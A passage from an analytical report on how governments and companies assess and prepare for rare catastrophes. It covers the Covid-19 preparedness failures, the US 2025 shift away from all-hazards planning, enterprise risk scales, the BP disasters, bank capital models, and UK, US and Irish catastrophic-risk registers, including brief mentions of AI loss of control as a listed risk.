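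Officials also received two detailed warnings in 2019. One came in July, when FEMA published the method for its first national Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), with nine catastrophic scenarios. In one scenario, a new flu strain made about 30% of the population severely ill, overwhelmed hospitals and caused shortages of medical equipment, with a vaccine possibly months away. FEMA later said it had not intended the assessment to drive spending decisions by itself.

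The second warning came from Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that the Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August. Nineteen federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part. In the scenario, travellers brought a new flu virus from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The department's draft report in October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and how states should request supplies. It also found that American factories could not make enough protective equipment.

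In the few months before Covid-19 arrived, officials might have been able to settle who was in charge, but nobody could have built new factories. Officials had known about the missing masks for a decade.

That same October, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for pandemic preparedness, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the UK second. Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative developed the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, and based it largely on published laws, plans and capacities. By mid-2023 Covid-19 had killed more than 1.1 million Americans, about one in 300, and the UK's death rate was about the same.

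Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths, once they adjusted for age and for deaths that official counts had missed. The United States was a striking exception. Its overall score hid serious weaknesses, including a rank of 175th for access to healthcare, and the index could not predict how well leaders would use the country's resources.

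Many of the failures involved things that only a pandemic requires. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, which delayed testing for weeks. *National Preparedness* (Reese and Stienstra, 2021), a report for Congress, describes continuing difficulties obtaining tests, managing protective equipment and distributing vaccines. FEMA took over coordination of the federal response in March 2020 and brought experience in moving supplies, but that experience could not make up for the failure to buy enough masks beforehand.

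### Why voters may discourage preparation

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra offered one explanation for why governments leave known gaps open, as the US has, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They studied five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. For each county, they combined data on the vote for the president's party, federal spending on disaster relief, federal spending on preparedness and damage from severe weather. They estimated how changes in spending related to changes in the vote, controlling for the damage and for lasting differences between counties.

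Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Over roughly the same period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness.

Suppose a president has $100 million to spend before an election. If the estimate is right, spending it on preparedness would prevent about $1.5 billion of damage, much of it after the president has left office. Spending it on relief would help people who know they received it, and some of them may vote accordingly. So the president has a political reason to choose relief even after reading an accurate risk assessment.

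The study cannot establish this as firmly as an experiment could, because disasters and federal money do not reach counties at random. The $15 figure is also uncertain, and Helmuth cites another study that estimated that each dollar of federal mitigation spending saves $6. But both estimates suggest that the government spends too little on preparedness. The data cover storms and floods, which voters see fairly often. Voters may reward pandemic preparation even less, since most will never see it used, although a very frightening threat can attract money, as terrorism did after 2001.

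If voters respond in this way, moving a risk to a separate register or ranking it higher on a shared one would not make preparing for it more popular. Laws that require minimum stocks might help, as might auditors who publish the gaps each year. But GAO's reviews suggest that publishing the gaps is not enough by itself, because FEMA has known about many of the same gaps since 2012.

Since then, the federal government has continued to spend far more on relief than on preparedness. GAO counted at least $460 billion in federal disaster assistance from 2005 to 2019, compared with $52 billion in preparedness grants from 2002 to 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* reports that some scholars and insurers think the law's emphasis on relief may discourage communities from protecting themselves.

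### The move away from all-hazards planning

The policy reversal began on 18 March 2025, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. The order required officials to review national preparedness policies, including Presidential Policy Directive 8, and recommend changes that would "move away from an all-hazards approach". It also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and a National Risk Register within 240 days.

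According to the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, about a year late, the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". The government argues that the approach suits isolated emergencies better than disruption that spreads through many systems. It also objects that Washington has become responsible for even the most routine incidents, that disasters cost taxpayers more and more, and that many states rely too much on federal money for problems they could predict.

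Covid-19 supports the first argument, because plans that depended on help from neighbouring states failed when every state needed help. The complaint about routine incidents also has some support outside the administration. The Congressional Research Service notes that both GAO and FEMA have found the damage thresholds for one major kind of federal aid too low.

Rising costs and reliance on federal money are not good reasons to stop planning for shared tasks. Repairing a flooded town costs the same whether planners began with a base plan or a flood scenario. The federal government could make states pay a larger share and still ask them to have one evacuation plan for all hazards. The "risk-informed approach" favored in the order is also a smaller change than it sounds, because communities already choose specific threats at the start of a THIRA.

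The strategy calls for officials to quantify risk from "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This could be useful, since preparing for an impossible disaster wastes money. But the strategy does not explain how to tell a fantastical scenario from a merely unfamiliar one. In 2019, a planner might have called the simultaneous closure of most American schools an extreme scenario. Officials could easily dismiss loss of control of an AI system in the same way, because there is no historical record from which to calculate its probability.

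Other parts of the strategy could help with rare disasters. It tells the federal government to concentrate on events that no state can manage alone. If states did take over routine floods and storms, federal staff would have more time for catastrophes. The strategy also warns against preparing only for a repeat of the latest disaster. An earlier law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, requires officials to assess some of the largest risks.

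Emergency managers doubt that states can take over so much from the federal government. IAEM-USA and NEMA's *Emergency Management Performance Grants* (2026), a report by two emergency managers' associations, argues that the main all-hazards grant is more important than ever because the federal government is giving states and local agencies more to do. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025) found that states and local governments vary widely in their ability to respond. Officials asked for clear communication and time to prepare before any change.

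Helmuth makes the case with figures from Kentucky, which has received $2.9 billion in federal disaster aid since 2017, while its legislature limited one department's disaster spending to $100 million over two financial years. Kentucky's governor argued that if the government divided FEMA's money among the 50 states, the overhead of 50 separate systems would use up most of it. Helmuth also fears that states would compete for the same experienced staff, and that a plan based on past risks would become outdated as the climate changes.

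Some of this overlaps with a wider dispute about FEMA's size. A council that Trump created to review the agency approved its final report in May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it recommended a smaller workforce and higher damage thresholds for some federal aid. Several emergency management organisations had urged the council to preserve FEMA's staff. Such cuts could weaken the response to rare disasters as well as common ones, because the people who manage a catastrophe learn much of their job by responding to ordinary hurricanes.

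The promised National Risk Register could give the US a system closer to Britain's. The order requires the register to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and their users, and requires those figures to inform federal budget priorities. This would link ranking to spending more directly than the UK does. Read literally, though, the wording excludes accidents, which are neither natural nor malign. The register might therefore omit a blackout caused by an AI system's own error, although it would cover a cyber attack that used AI.

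The register was due in mid-November 2025, but the strategy still described it as forthcoming in June 2026, and no public version appears to have followed. The order requires officials to publish the strategy but only to develop the register, so a restricted version may exist. States and companies would struggle to use a restricted register to guide their own investment, which is one of its purposes under the order.

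FEMA already has a similarly named public tool, the National Risk Index, which scores communities' risk from natural hazards. It does not cover terrorism or pandemics, so it cannot serve as the promised register. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found in September that FEMA had not adequately explained how planners should use the scores to reduce risk. DHS rejected one of GAO's recommendations, to do more testing of how changes in data and methods affect the scores, saying it had no further data updates planned.

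## How companies list rare disasters beside routine risks

Companies that use enterprise risk management (ERM) also keep rare disasters and routine problems on one list. They choose their own scales, which often suit problems that come up every few years. After very large losses, the oil industry and bank regulators tried to measure rare disasters separately, with mixed results.

### The ERM cycle

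COSO and ISO 31000, the two main enterprise risk management (ERM) standards, describe much the same cycle. A chemical manufacturer, for example, might worry about both late deliveries and a storage tank exploding.

The board first sets a risk appetite, the kinds and amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of its objectives. COSO uses this term, while ISO 31000 asks organisations to set "risk criteria". The manufacturer might accept that 2% of its deliveries arrive late, and managers can check each month whether they are within that limit. The board might also say it has no appetite for deaths, but any plant that stores flammable liquid has some chance of killing people. Unless the board names a figure, such as one explosion in 10,000 years, managers cannot tell whether they are meeting its wishes.

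Staff then identify risks through surveys, interviews or workshops. In a set of slides titled *ERM Methodologies*, Packard, the head of risk management at the University of Massachusetts, warns that surveys lose context and that the right people may not attend a workshop. If the engineer who knows about a corroded valve misses the workshop, the tank may be left off the list.

Next, staff score each risk, either before or after allowing for controls such as alarms and relief valves. Packard points out that scoring before controls gives a baseline, while scoring after them requires people to know how well the controls work. The manufacturer tests its delivery system every day but may go decades without fully testing the equipment that prevents an explosion. A low score after controls may therefore reflect only an assumption that the equipment works.

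Each risk then gets an owner, who decides what to do about it. The University of North Carolina Wilmington's *Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Program* page describes the usual rule, which is to monitor risks within the university's risk appetite and act on those outside it. Finally, managers report to the board, often with a list of the top ten risks. A disaster that ranks fifteenth may therefore have an owner but never be discussed at a board meeting.

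### A university's scale

Neither standard prescribes a likelihood scale. The University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale*, which covers the financial year 2026, has four bands:

| Rating | Points | Chance | Or how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | Over 75% | More than twice a year |
| Medium | 3 | 50–75% | Once or twice a year |
| Low | 2 | 25–50% | Once every two to five years |
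| Negligible | 1 | Up to 25% | Less than once in five years |

Before Covid-19, UK officials used an estimate that a pandemic had a 3% chance of happening each year. This scale rates such a pandemic "Negligible" based on likelihood alone, and the rating would stay the same if new evidence raised the chance to 20%.

The university also rates six kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and urgency from 1 to 3, then multiplies likelihood, impact and urgency to get a score (University of Massachusetts, 2023). Adding the six impact ratings before multiplying reproduces the order of all 29 risks in the 2026 register, which includes the ratings (University of Massachusetts, 2025). By this method, the top risk, financial sustainability, scores 4 × 19 × 3, or 228.

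The register has no separate entry for a pandemic. A pandemic with the worst possible rating for every impact and for urgency would score 1 × 24 × 3, or 72, and rank fifteenth, just below breaking the rules of college sport. With the lowest urgency rating, it would score 24 and rank above only poor oversight of student organisations.

The likelihood scale lowers the scores of rare events less than its labels suggest. A risk rated "High" gets only four times as many points as a pandemic, although it is at least 25 times as likely in a given year. The impact scale hides catastrophes more than the likelihood scale does. The top band for life safety in the University of Massachusetts' *FY26 Consequence Rating Scale* starts at one death or permanent disability and, like the UK's top band, has no upper limit, so one death gets the same 4 points as any larger number. Several days of "viral" criticism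 on social media also get 4 points, under reputation.

These scales may be adequate for a university planning over a two-year ERM cycle. Other scales accommodate rare events a little better. The rarest band in Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating* is for events expected within 25 years, which is still shorter than the average of about 33 years between events with a 3% annual chance. Temple University's *Steps in the Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Process* adds speed of onset and preparedness to the score, so a rare event can rank higher if nobody has prepared for it.

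Massachusetts partly avoids the problem by listing the "inability to maintain" plans for all hazards, including infectious disease, extreme weather and shootings. This entry ranks tenth and has a likelihood of "Medium", because a plan can become outdated in any year even if a pandemic is rare. But good plans for a shooting could hide poor plans for a pandemic, a problem similar to that of the Welsh Government's "disruption event". Artificial intelligence ranks eighth, but the university defines that risk as failing to set rules for using AI or to take advantage of it.

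Risks in the top ten seem to get closer attention. In the University of Massachusetts' *Enterprise Risk Management Program Update* (2026), a presentation to trustees, risks new to the top ten were also new to the process for assessing countermeasures. Staff had assessed 35 countermeasures for the top risk alone.

The ERM programme was still useful in a pandemic that it had not ranked. The University of Massachusetts (2022) reports that its programme coordinated the purchase of tests and protective equipment when both were scarce, and helped the campuses agree on minimum standards for testing and vaccination. Staff from each campus already met regularly to discuss risks, so they had a group that could take on the new work. The benefit apparently came more from those working relationships than from the scores.

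### What companies told investors about pandemics

Companies rarely publish their internal risk registers, but US-listed companies must describe their main risks in an annual report called Form 10-K. In 2018 the reports of 2,427 companies outside the health industries had a risk section that software could find and search. Only 509 of these (21%) used any of 18 terms such as "pandemic", "infectious disease", "SARS" or "swine flu". The word "pandemic" appeared in 12.6% of them.

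The companies that mentioned disease were not consistently the ones it later hurt. Three-quarters of restaurant and hotel companies used at least one of the terms, but fewer than 6% of oil companies did. Oil shares fell by nearly 60% between early February and late March 2020, partly because of a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia. Across industries, the correlation between mentioning disease and share returns over those weeks was 0.137. If the most exposed industries had given the most warnings, it should have been strongly negative.

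Larger companies seem to have mentioned pandemics more often. MacDonald, Endres-Dighe and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of Fortune 500 Companies in 2018 Did Not Recognize Risk*, searched 463 reports from the largest US companies by revenue and found the word "pandemic" in 33% of them. No company that made vehicles or vehicle parts used "pandemic", "epidemic" or "outbreak", although the industry relied heavily on foreign suppliers. Schoenfeld (2020), in *The Invisible Business Risk of the Covid-19 Pandemic*, read the risk sections of companies in the S&P 500 share index by hand, which can catch warnings that a keyword search would miss, and found that 46% included pandemics or related risks.

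These figures are weak evidence of how companies managed the risk. A company might have had a detailed pandemic plan and not mentioned it, or described the danger in other words. Another might have copied a sentence about epidemics from last year's report to protect itself from lawsuits, and that sentence would show only that the company had recognized the risk.

Schoenfeld found that when Covid-19 arrived, shares fell by an average of 32% between January and March 2020, both in companies that had listed pandemics as a risk and in those that had not. Listing pandemics did not predict a company's losses even after he controlled for industry and size. Norwegian Cruise Line had warned that epidemics could reduce demand for cruises, and its shares fell by 86%.

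Other studies found that shares in companies that had listed pandemics were more volatile. Kühne Logistics University's *COVID-19 Paper*, which summarises an analysis of more than 3,400 reports, says that these shares fell further on bad news, such as the US ban on travel from Europe, and gained more on good news, such as the government's stimulus package. Theile, Hoberg and Singhal (2021), in *Are Disclosures of Pandemics as a Source of Risk Informative?*, estimated that the pandemic raised volatility by a median of 6% to 10% at 792 such companies. These companies may have correctly recognised that they were more exposed, or the warnings may have made investors nervous.

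None of this shows whether listing the risk helped companies prepare. A cruise line with excellent plans could still lose most of its value once governments stopped people from travelling. A fairer test would compare how quickly companies with similar exposure reopened or replaced a lost supplier. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2020) came a little closer in *Firm-Level Exposure to Epidemic Diseases*, finding some evidence that companies that had experienced SARS or swine flu were more optimistic about coping with Covid-19. But optimism doesn't show that they coped better, and any advantage came from living through an outbreak, not from listing the risk.

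The risk sections did contain useful information under other headings. *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19* (2020) links the falls in share prices to ordinary exposures that companies had described before the pandemic, such as dependence on travel, traditional shops or energy supply. A company could therefore have learned something about its pandemic risk by asking what would happen if customers stayed at home, even without knowing which disease might be the cause.

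### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

BP had plenty of safety data before the explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, but most of the figures its managers relied on measured a different danger. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast injured 180 people and killed 15 contract workers, who were in or near temporary trailers that managers had placed close to the unit.

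The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2007 that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history, although three people had died in major accidents there that year. At the board's urging, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The Baker Panel concluded in January 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases), and that this had badly distorted the company's view of the danger.

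Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and strains. A refinery can reduce these with better boots, handrails and training, but those measures won't repair a broken gauge on a tower. If a company cuts maintenance, the chance of an explosion rises, yet its injury rate might even improve for a while because fewer people are doing hazardous work.

The number of explosions is not a useful measure of a refinery's explosion risk. A refinery with a 2% chance of a major explosion each year has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. If poor maintenance doubles the annual chance to 4%, the refinery still has a 66% chance of going ten years without one, so its managers would probably have no major explosions to report to the board.

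Companies need to count warning signs that are more common than explosions and have the same causes. At Texas City, the equipment that released the liquid before the 2005 explosion had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. The pressure or liquid level had also been abnormally high in most start-ups of the tower involved over the previous five years, but managers had not investigated these as near misses.

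The industry later adopted separate measures for process safety. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidance on process-safety indicators in 2006, and the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard with four tiers in April 2010. Companies publicly report the top two tiers, which count leaks and other releases by severity. The third counts the times a safety system had to act or a process went beyond its safe limits. The fourth tracks routine safety work, such as whether inspections happen on time. The lower tiers provide enough data to show a trend at a single plant, but they are easier to manipulate, since a manager can complete every inspection on time and do each one badly.

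On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own measures, despite the deaths.

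The Chemical Safety Board found that the companies involved in the Deepwater Horizon blowout had again emphasised personal injuries at the expense of major hazards. But BP had introduced process-safety indicators after Texas City, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that they did not suit drilling. Counting leaks makes sense at a refinery, but on a rig, better warning signs are "kicks", when oil or gas unexpectedly enters the well, and how quickly the crew notices them. The crew had taken about half an hour to notice a kick in March, the month before the blowout. Better indicators might have prompted action after that, though they would not have corrected the faulty cement or the misread pressure test that contributed directly to the blowout.

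### How banks modelled rare losses

Banks have tried to estimate how much rare disasters could cost them. Their operational risk, meaning losses from failures of people, processes or systems or from outside events, includes both stolen card details and the kind of unauthorised trading that destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. In 2004 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed rules that let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against such losses. The models had to cover a loss that the bank would expect to exceed in only one year in a thousand.

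The rules let each bank choose its method, but the bank had to show that it had captured severe, rare losses. Many banks fitted one statistical curve to ordinary losses and another to those above a threshold. They estimated how often losses happened and how large they were, then simulated thousands of possible years. Because a bank had few large losses of its own, it also had to use other banks' losses, hypothetical scenarios and evidence about its controls.

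An example with invented figures shows why this changed priorities. A bank loses £1 million a year to 2,000 small frauds of £500 each. It also has a 1% chance each year of losing £1 billion to a rogue trader. The expected loss from the trader is £10 million a year, but the bank must hold about £1 billion, because a 1% event happens far more often than once in a thousand years. The small frauds barely affect that amount, but on a risk matrix they might well rank above the trader.

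Banks' internal models were weakest at estimating the rarest losses. A bank with ten years of records had to estimate its worst year in a thousand, and two reasonable curves could fit those records equally well but give very different answers. Banks also had a reason to prefer the curve that required less capital. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the models, citing their complexity and the difficulty of comparing banks that used different methods, and it confirmed the decision in 2017.

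The replacement is a standard formula based mainly on the size of a bank's business. Regulators can adjust it for the bank's average losses over the previous ten years, but the EU and the UK chose not to. The formula is crude, since two banks of the same size hold the same capital even if one has much better controls. Still, it lets regulators require banks to hold capital against rare losses without first agreeing on how likely those losses are. This capital protects depositors after a disaster but does little to stop a rogue trader.

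### Does ERM improve results?

Research on ERM as a whole is mixed, and most of it concerns financial companies. In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011), Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg studied 117 listed US insurers and found that those using ERM were worth about 20% more, after allowing for other differences. This may be because well-run insurers are more likely to adopt ERM. In *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (2011), Michael McShane, Anil Nair and Elzotbek Rustambekov used a credit-rating agency's scores for insurers' risk management. They found that value rose as companies improved their traditional risk management, but did not rise further when companies moved on to full ERM.

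Share value is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A company that skimps on protection against a once-in-a-century accident will probably look more profitable for decades, and its share price does not reflect the harm an accident would do to people outside the company.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli came closer to measuring protection against disaster in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored large US bank groups on the strength and independence of their risk managers, using evidence such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the 2007–08 financial crisis had less exposure to extreme losses during it. More cautious banks may also give their risk managers more power, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of that power from the effect of caution. Still, it measured whether risk managers had the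 standing to stop a profitable but dangerous trade, which a company can check without estimating the probability of a disaster.

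## Separate arrangements for catastrophic risks within shared systems

Banks put small frauds and rogue trading in the same model, but many used a different statistical curve for the largest losses. Some governments similarly keep a shared list of national risks but give the most severe ones stronger central leadership, a more detailed register or a longer assessment period. Most of these arrangements are only a few years old, so there is more evidence about their design than about their effects.

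### The Lords committee's short list

In 2021 the House of Lords committee on extreme risks proposed reorganising the National Security Risk Assessment around the consequences that many emergencies share. The committee also wanted a separate "smaller list of very high-consequence risks", which would include any other risk that needed specialised planning. Local planners could use the reorganised assessment to prepare for casualties or power cuts from any cause, while specialists planned for the particular demands of a pandemic.

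The committee also wanted officials to look 15 years ahead for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most significant risks, and five years ahead for the rest. Ministers would discuss the largest cross-departmental risks one at a time. An independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience would set standards and audit departments, and the government would adopt a spending target for resilience based on the capabilities the office thought necessary. This would have linked risk assessment to both spending and readiness.

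The *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Government, 2022) accepted many of the committee's recommendations and rejected only two outright, neither of which concerned the largest risks. But the government did not commit to the short list, the 15-year assessments or the spending target. It argued that the NSRA already produced planning assumptions based on common consequences, and that officials developed special capabilities for especially damaging risks. It agreed to write a pandemic plan, but thought its general crisis handbook was enough for most other risks.

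The government considered estimates for attacks too uncertain beyond two years. That is a fair reason not to score the chance of an attack 15 years away, but a weaker one for not asking which laboratories or power lines the country might need by then, since these can take many years to build.

### Hallett's "wholly different category"

Hallett distinguished whole-system emergencies from others mainly by their scale. A rail accident is largely a matter for the transport department, and a flood for the environment department, but a severe pandemic involves every department.

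She argued that such emergencies belong in a "wholly different category" because they can spiral, partly through the government's own response. In her example, ministers restrict daily life to control a disease, then borrow heavily to support people who cannot work. The debt later leaves less money for healthcare, which causes a second health crisis. Acting too slowly could also lead to social and economic collapse. Somebody therefore has to weigh harms to health, education and the economy against one another, which no single department can do.

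The UK's usual model gives each risk a lead department, whatever the risk's size. Oliver Letwin, who oversaw resilience as a minister until 2016, told Hallett that one department could not "own" a whole-system risk. An internal government review in February 2022 had also concluded that the model could stall in new kinds of crisis that did not fit one department. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up.

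The government broadly agreed with Hallett's diagnosis but chose milder remedies:

| Hallett's advice | What the government decided |
|---|---|
| End the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge | Keep the model, with the Cabinet Office as co-leader |
| Agree one definition of a whole-system emergency | Concentrate on risks with a catastrophic impact score in the NSRA |
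| Write one UK-wide strategy for these emergencies | Rely on the Resilience Action Plan, the NSRA and a plan for each risk, because a single strategy would be "unwieldy" |
| Create an independent statutory body to advise on them | Use panels of outside experts instead |
| Report to Parliament at least every three years | Make a statement every year |

In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd January 2025* (2025), a minister defended the lead-department model for "lower-scale emergencies". In the written reply, the model was kept for catastrophic risks too. The UK Government later said that moving these responsibilities to the centre would duplicate work and confuse people about whom to deal with. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the company that runs the electricity system to restore supply. Other departments would look after hospitals and schools,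 and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them.

This is a good argument for leaving technical work with the energy department, which knows the industry. But as Hallett points out, a lead department cannot overrule the Treasury or the Home Office. The government relies on the Cabinet Office to take such disputes to the ministerial committee on resilience.

### A plan for each catastrophic risk

By July 2025 the Cabinet Office had written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with help from the lead departments. Each plan gives indicative thresholds for when the Cabinet Office would take over leading the response, and sets out who would do what and which data they would need. Officials separately mapped the knock-on effects of these risks to find gaps in existing plans.

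The plans apply the Amber Book, the government's general crisis handbook. Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* that the new edition was the first update in more than a decade. The Cabinet Office leads the response to a whole-system crisis and shares responsibility for prior planning with the department that owns the risk.

Written thresholds could prevent hesitation like that after Hurricane Katrina, when American officials never used their plan's special annex for catastrophes. But the British thresholds are not automatic. The UK Government says the prime minister still decides when central government should take over, so the decision could still be slow.

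The Cabinet Office also co-chairs boards for several of the catastrophic risks. These boards now meet more often and examine individual sectors' plans in more depth. But joint leadership has failed before. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had co-chairs from the Cabinet Office and the health department from February 2018, and it later went a year without meeting. By then no committee of ministers was asking about its progress. A ministerial committee does oversee the new boards, which is probably a more important change than the second chair.

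The UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, is to convene panels of outside experts who will read the plans for each whole-system risk and interview officials. When an MP asked in April 2026 which plans the academy had scrutinised over the previous year, Jarvis (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*, replied that the Cabinet Office had developed an assurance programme for the most significant risks in the NSRA.

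### Which risks qualify

Hallett's definition depends on how much of government and society an emergency involves, whereas the government's depends on an impact score. Scoring is quick and prevents departments from arguing over every case, but a mistake can deprive a risk of its special arrangements. In 2023, officials put the loss of drinking water in the lowest impact band, and they now put it in the highest. If the current rule had applied in 2023, the Cabinet Office would have had no reason to write a central plan for it.

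Some risks just below the line may also need a whole-of-government response. "Digital resilience failure" scores 4 for impact on the 2026 register, although a severe IT outage could disrupt hospitals, banks and transport on the same day. A nuclear exchange between other countries also scores 4. The government could identify more of these risks by adding a second test, such as how many departments would have to act in the first week.

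The rule fits AI particularly badly. As a chronic risk, AI has no impact score, so it cannot qualify however serious officials think it is. An acute event involving AI could qualify, but only if someone first wrote a scenario for it and scored it as catastrophic. The technology department's own AI risk register has an entry for loss of control, but that entry alone does not bring in the Cabinet Office.

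### A specialist register for health

A department can also keep a more detailed register beneath the national one. The UKHSA's Health Security Risk Assessment, published in June 2026, is the first to compare the range of health emergencies the agency has to consider. It covers 22 risks over five years, including Ebola, dengue, contaminated food and extreme heat. Flu and coronavirus pandemics have separate entries, so planners can no longer treat one as a stand-in for the other.

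The assessment uses nearly the same method as the National Risk Register. Where both documents cover a risk, UKHSA uses the national scenario, so that a hospital does not have to plan for two versions of the same pandemic. The assessment gives more weight to health, with measures such as the number of days patients would spend in critical care.

For some risks, the agency also assesses whether certain groups would suffer more than the rest of the population. These groups include people in prison, people who receive adult social care, ethnic minority groups and the most deprived fifth of the population. A local public health director can now see which groups are likely to need extra help with a particular disease.

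Unlike the national register's pandemic entry, the specialist register does not cover Disease X. The agency left it out because it did not think its method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects a new disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios. This is safer than assuming, as before, that flu could represent every pandemic, because the scenarios now cover five routes of transmission. But it is still the same kind of assumption, and the agency acknowledges that it cannot guarantee the resemblance.

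The assessment is too recent to have much of a record. It describes risks without advising how to manage them, so its influence will depend on whether health bodies use it to change their plans and budgets. It also cannot help a minister choose between preparing for a pandemic and preparing for a power cut, a choice that still requires the national register.

### The American assessment of global catastrophes

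The United States went further and assessed the largest risks in a separate document. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence law. The Act covers events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, or cause human extinction. It requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of these risks that covers the next 30 years.

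Assessing risks over a longer period makes rare events harder to dismiss. An event with a 0.1% chance each year has about a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, the UK's usual assessment period, but about a 3% chance within 30 years.

The department and FEMA asked a research centre run by RAND, an American policy institute, to help them meet the requirement. The resulting report covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) introduced the findings to a wider audience. Overall, the report found that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

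The American assessment covers only global catastrophes, so it avoids the problem of the UK's open-ended top impact band. An event that killed 2,000 people would reach that band but would fall outside the American assessment's scope.

Van Abel and colleagues assessed AI partly by how it could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, and how it could disrupt government, the economy and critical infrastructure. They also considered "global human disempowerment", which is close to a worldwide loss of control.

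This approach recognises that AI can cause harm in many ways, but it makes the six risks hard to add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophic pandemic has a 10% chance over 30 years, including 2 percentage points from pandemics that someone creates with AI's help. Suppose AI also has a 3% chance of causing some other catastrophe. An assessor could reasonably put the total risk from AI at 5%. Adding that to the 10% for pandemics gives 15%, but this counts the AI-assisted pandemics twice, and the correct total is about 13%. A separate entry for AI is still useful because one safeguard on AI systems might reduce several of these dangers.

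The Act calls for a new report only every ten years. That is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but AI has changed enormously in the two years since RAND's report. A government that waited for the next edition would be relying on a very outdated account of what AI systems can do.

The Act also required FEMA to add to federal response plans a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, and it required an exercise to test that strategy. These steps could improve readiness, which an assessment alone cannot do. But in its 2026 resilience strategy, the federal government tells officials to avoid "speculative" scenarios, which may make it harder to win support for work on events that have never happened.

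In a later RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which laws and policies could best reduce the chance of events such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control. They used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. A government deciding what to fund needs this kind of policy comparison as well as a list of hazards.

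### Ireland's track for emerging risks

In *Scanning for Impact*, McMullan, Reilly and colleagues describe adding horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new problems, to Ireland's 2023 national risk assessment so that it could include risks officials cannot yet score. They define emerging risks as risks that are not ready for a full assessment but are likely to appear in the medium to long term. These often have no historical precedent, so any figure for their likelihood would be close to a guess.

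The researchers proposed that the government's emergency planning task force should review emerging risks every year alongside the main scored risks, with a separate form for each kind. Officials worried about an unfamiliar danger could then raise it without inventing a probability. The same approach would have given Disease X a place in the British health assessment and could work for loss of control of an AI system.

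However, an emerging risk is not necessarily catastrophic, and a long list of vague possibilities could waste the task force's time. Without a score, an emerging risk may also lose out on funding to a risk with an estimated cost, such as a flood. The task force would need to give each emerging risk a next step, such as commissioning research or writing a first scenario.

### Gaps, secrecy and slow catastrophes

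Separate arrangements can both duplicate work and leave gaps. Before Covid-19, the health department had its own flu programme, which overlapped with the work of the cross-government flu board. Yet Hallett found that officials had given too little thought to whether parts of the separate programme for small, dangerous outbreaks could help control a pandemic.

The Cabinet Office's mapping of knock-on effects should help to find such gaps, but few people can check the result because the operational plans for catastrophic risks are internal. The government has good reasons to keep some details from attackers, such as which substations engineers would restore first, but hospitals, councils and companies need to know what it expects of them. The expert panels will be able to read the plans, and the government has promised to publish the panels' conclusions unless security prevents it.

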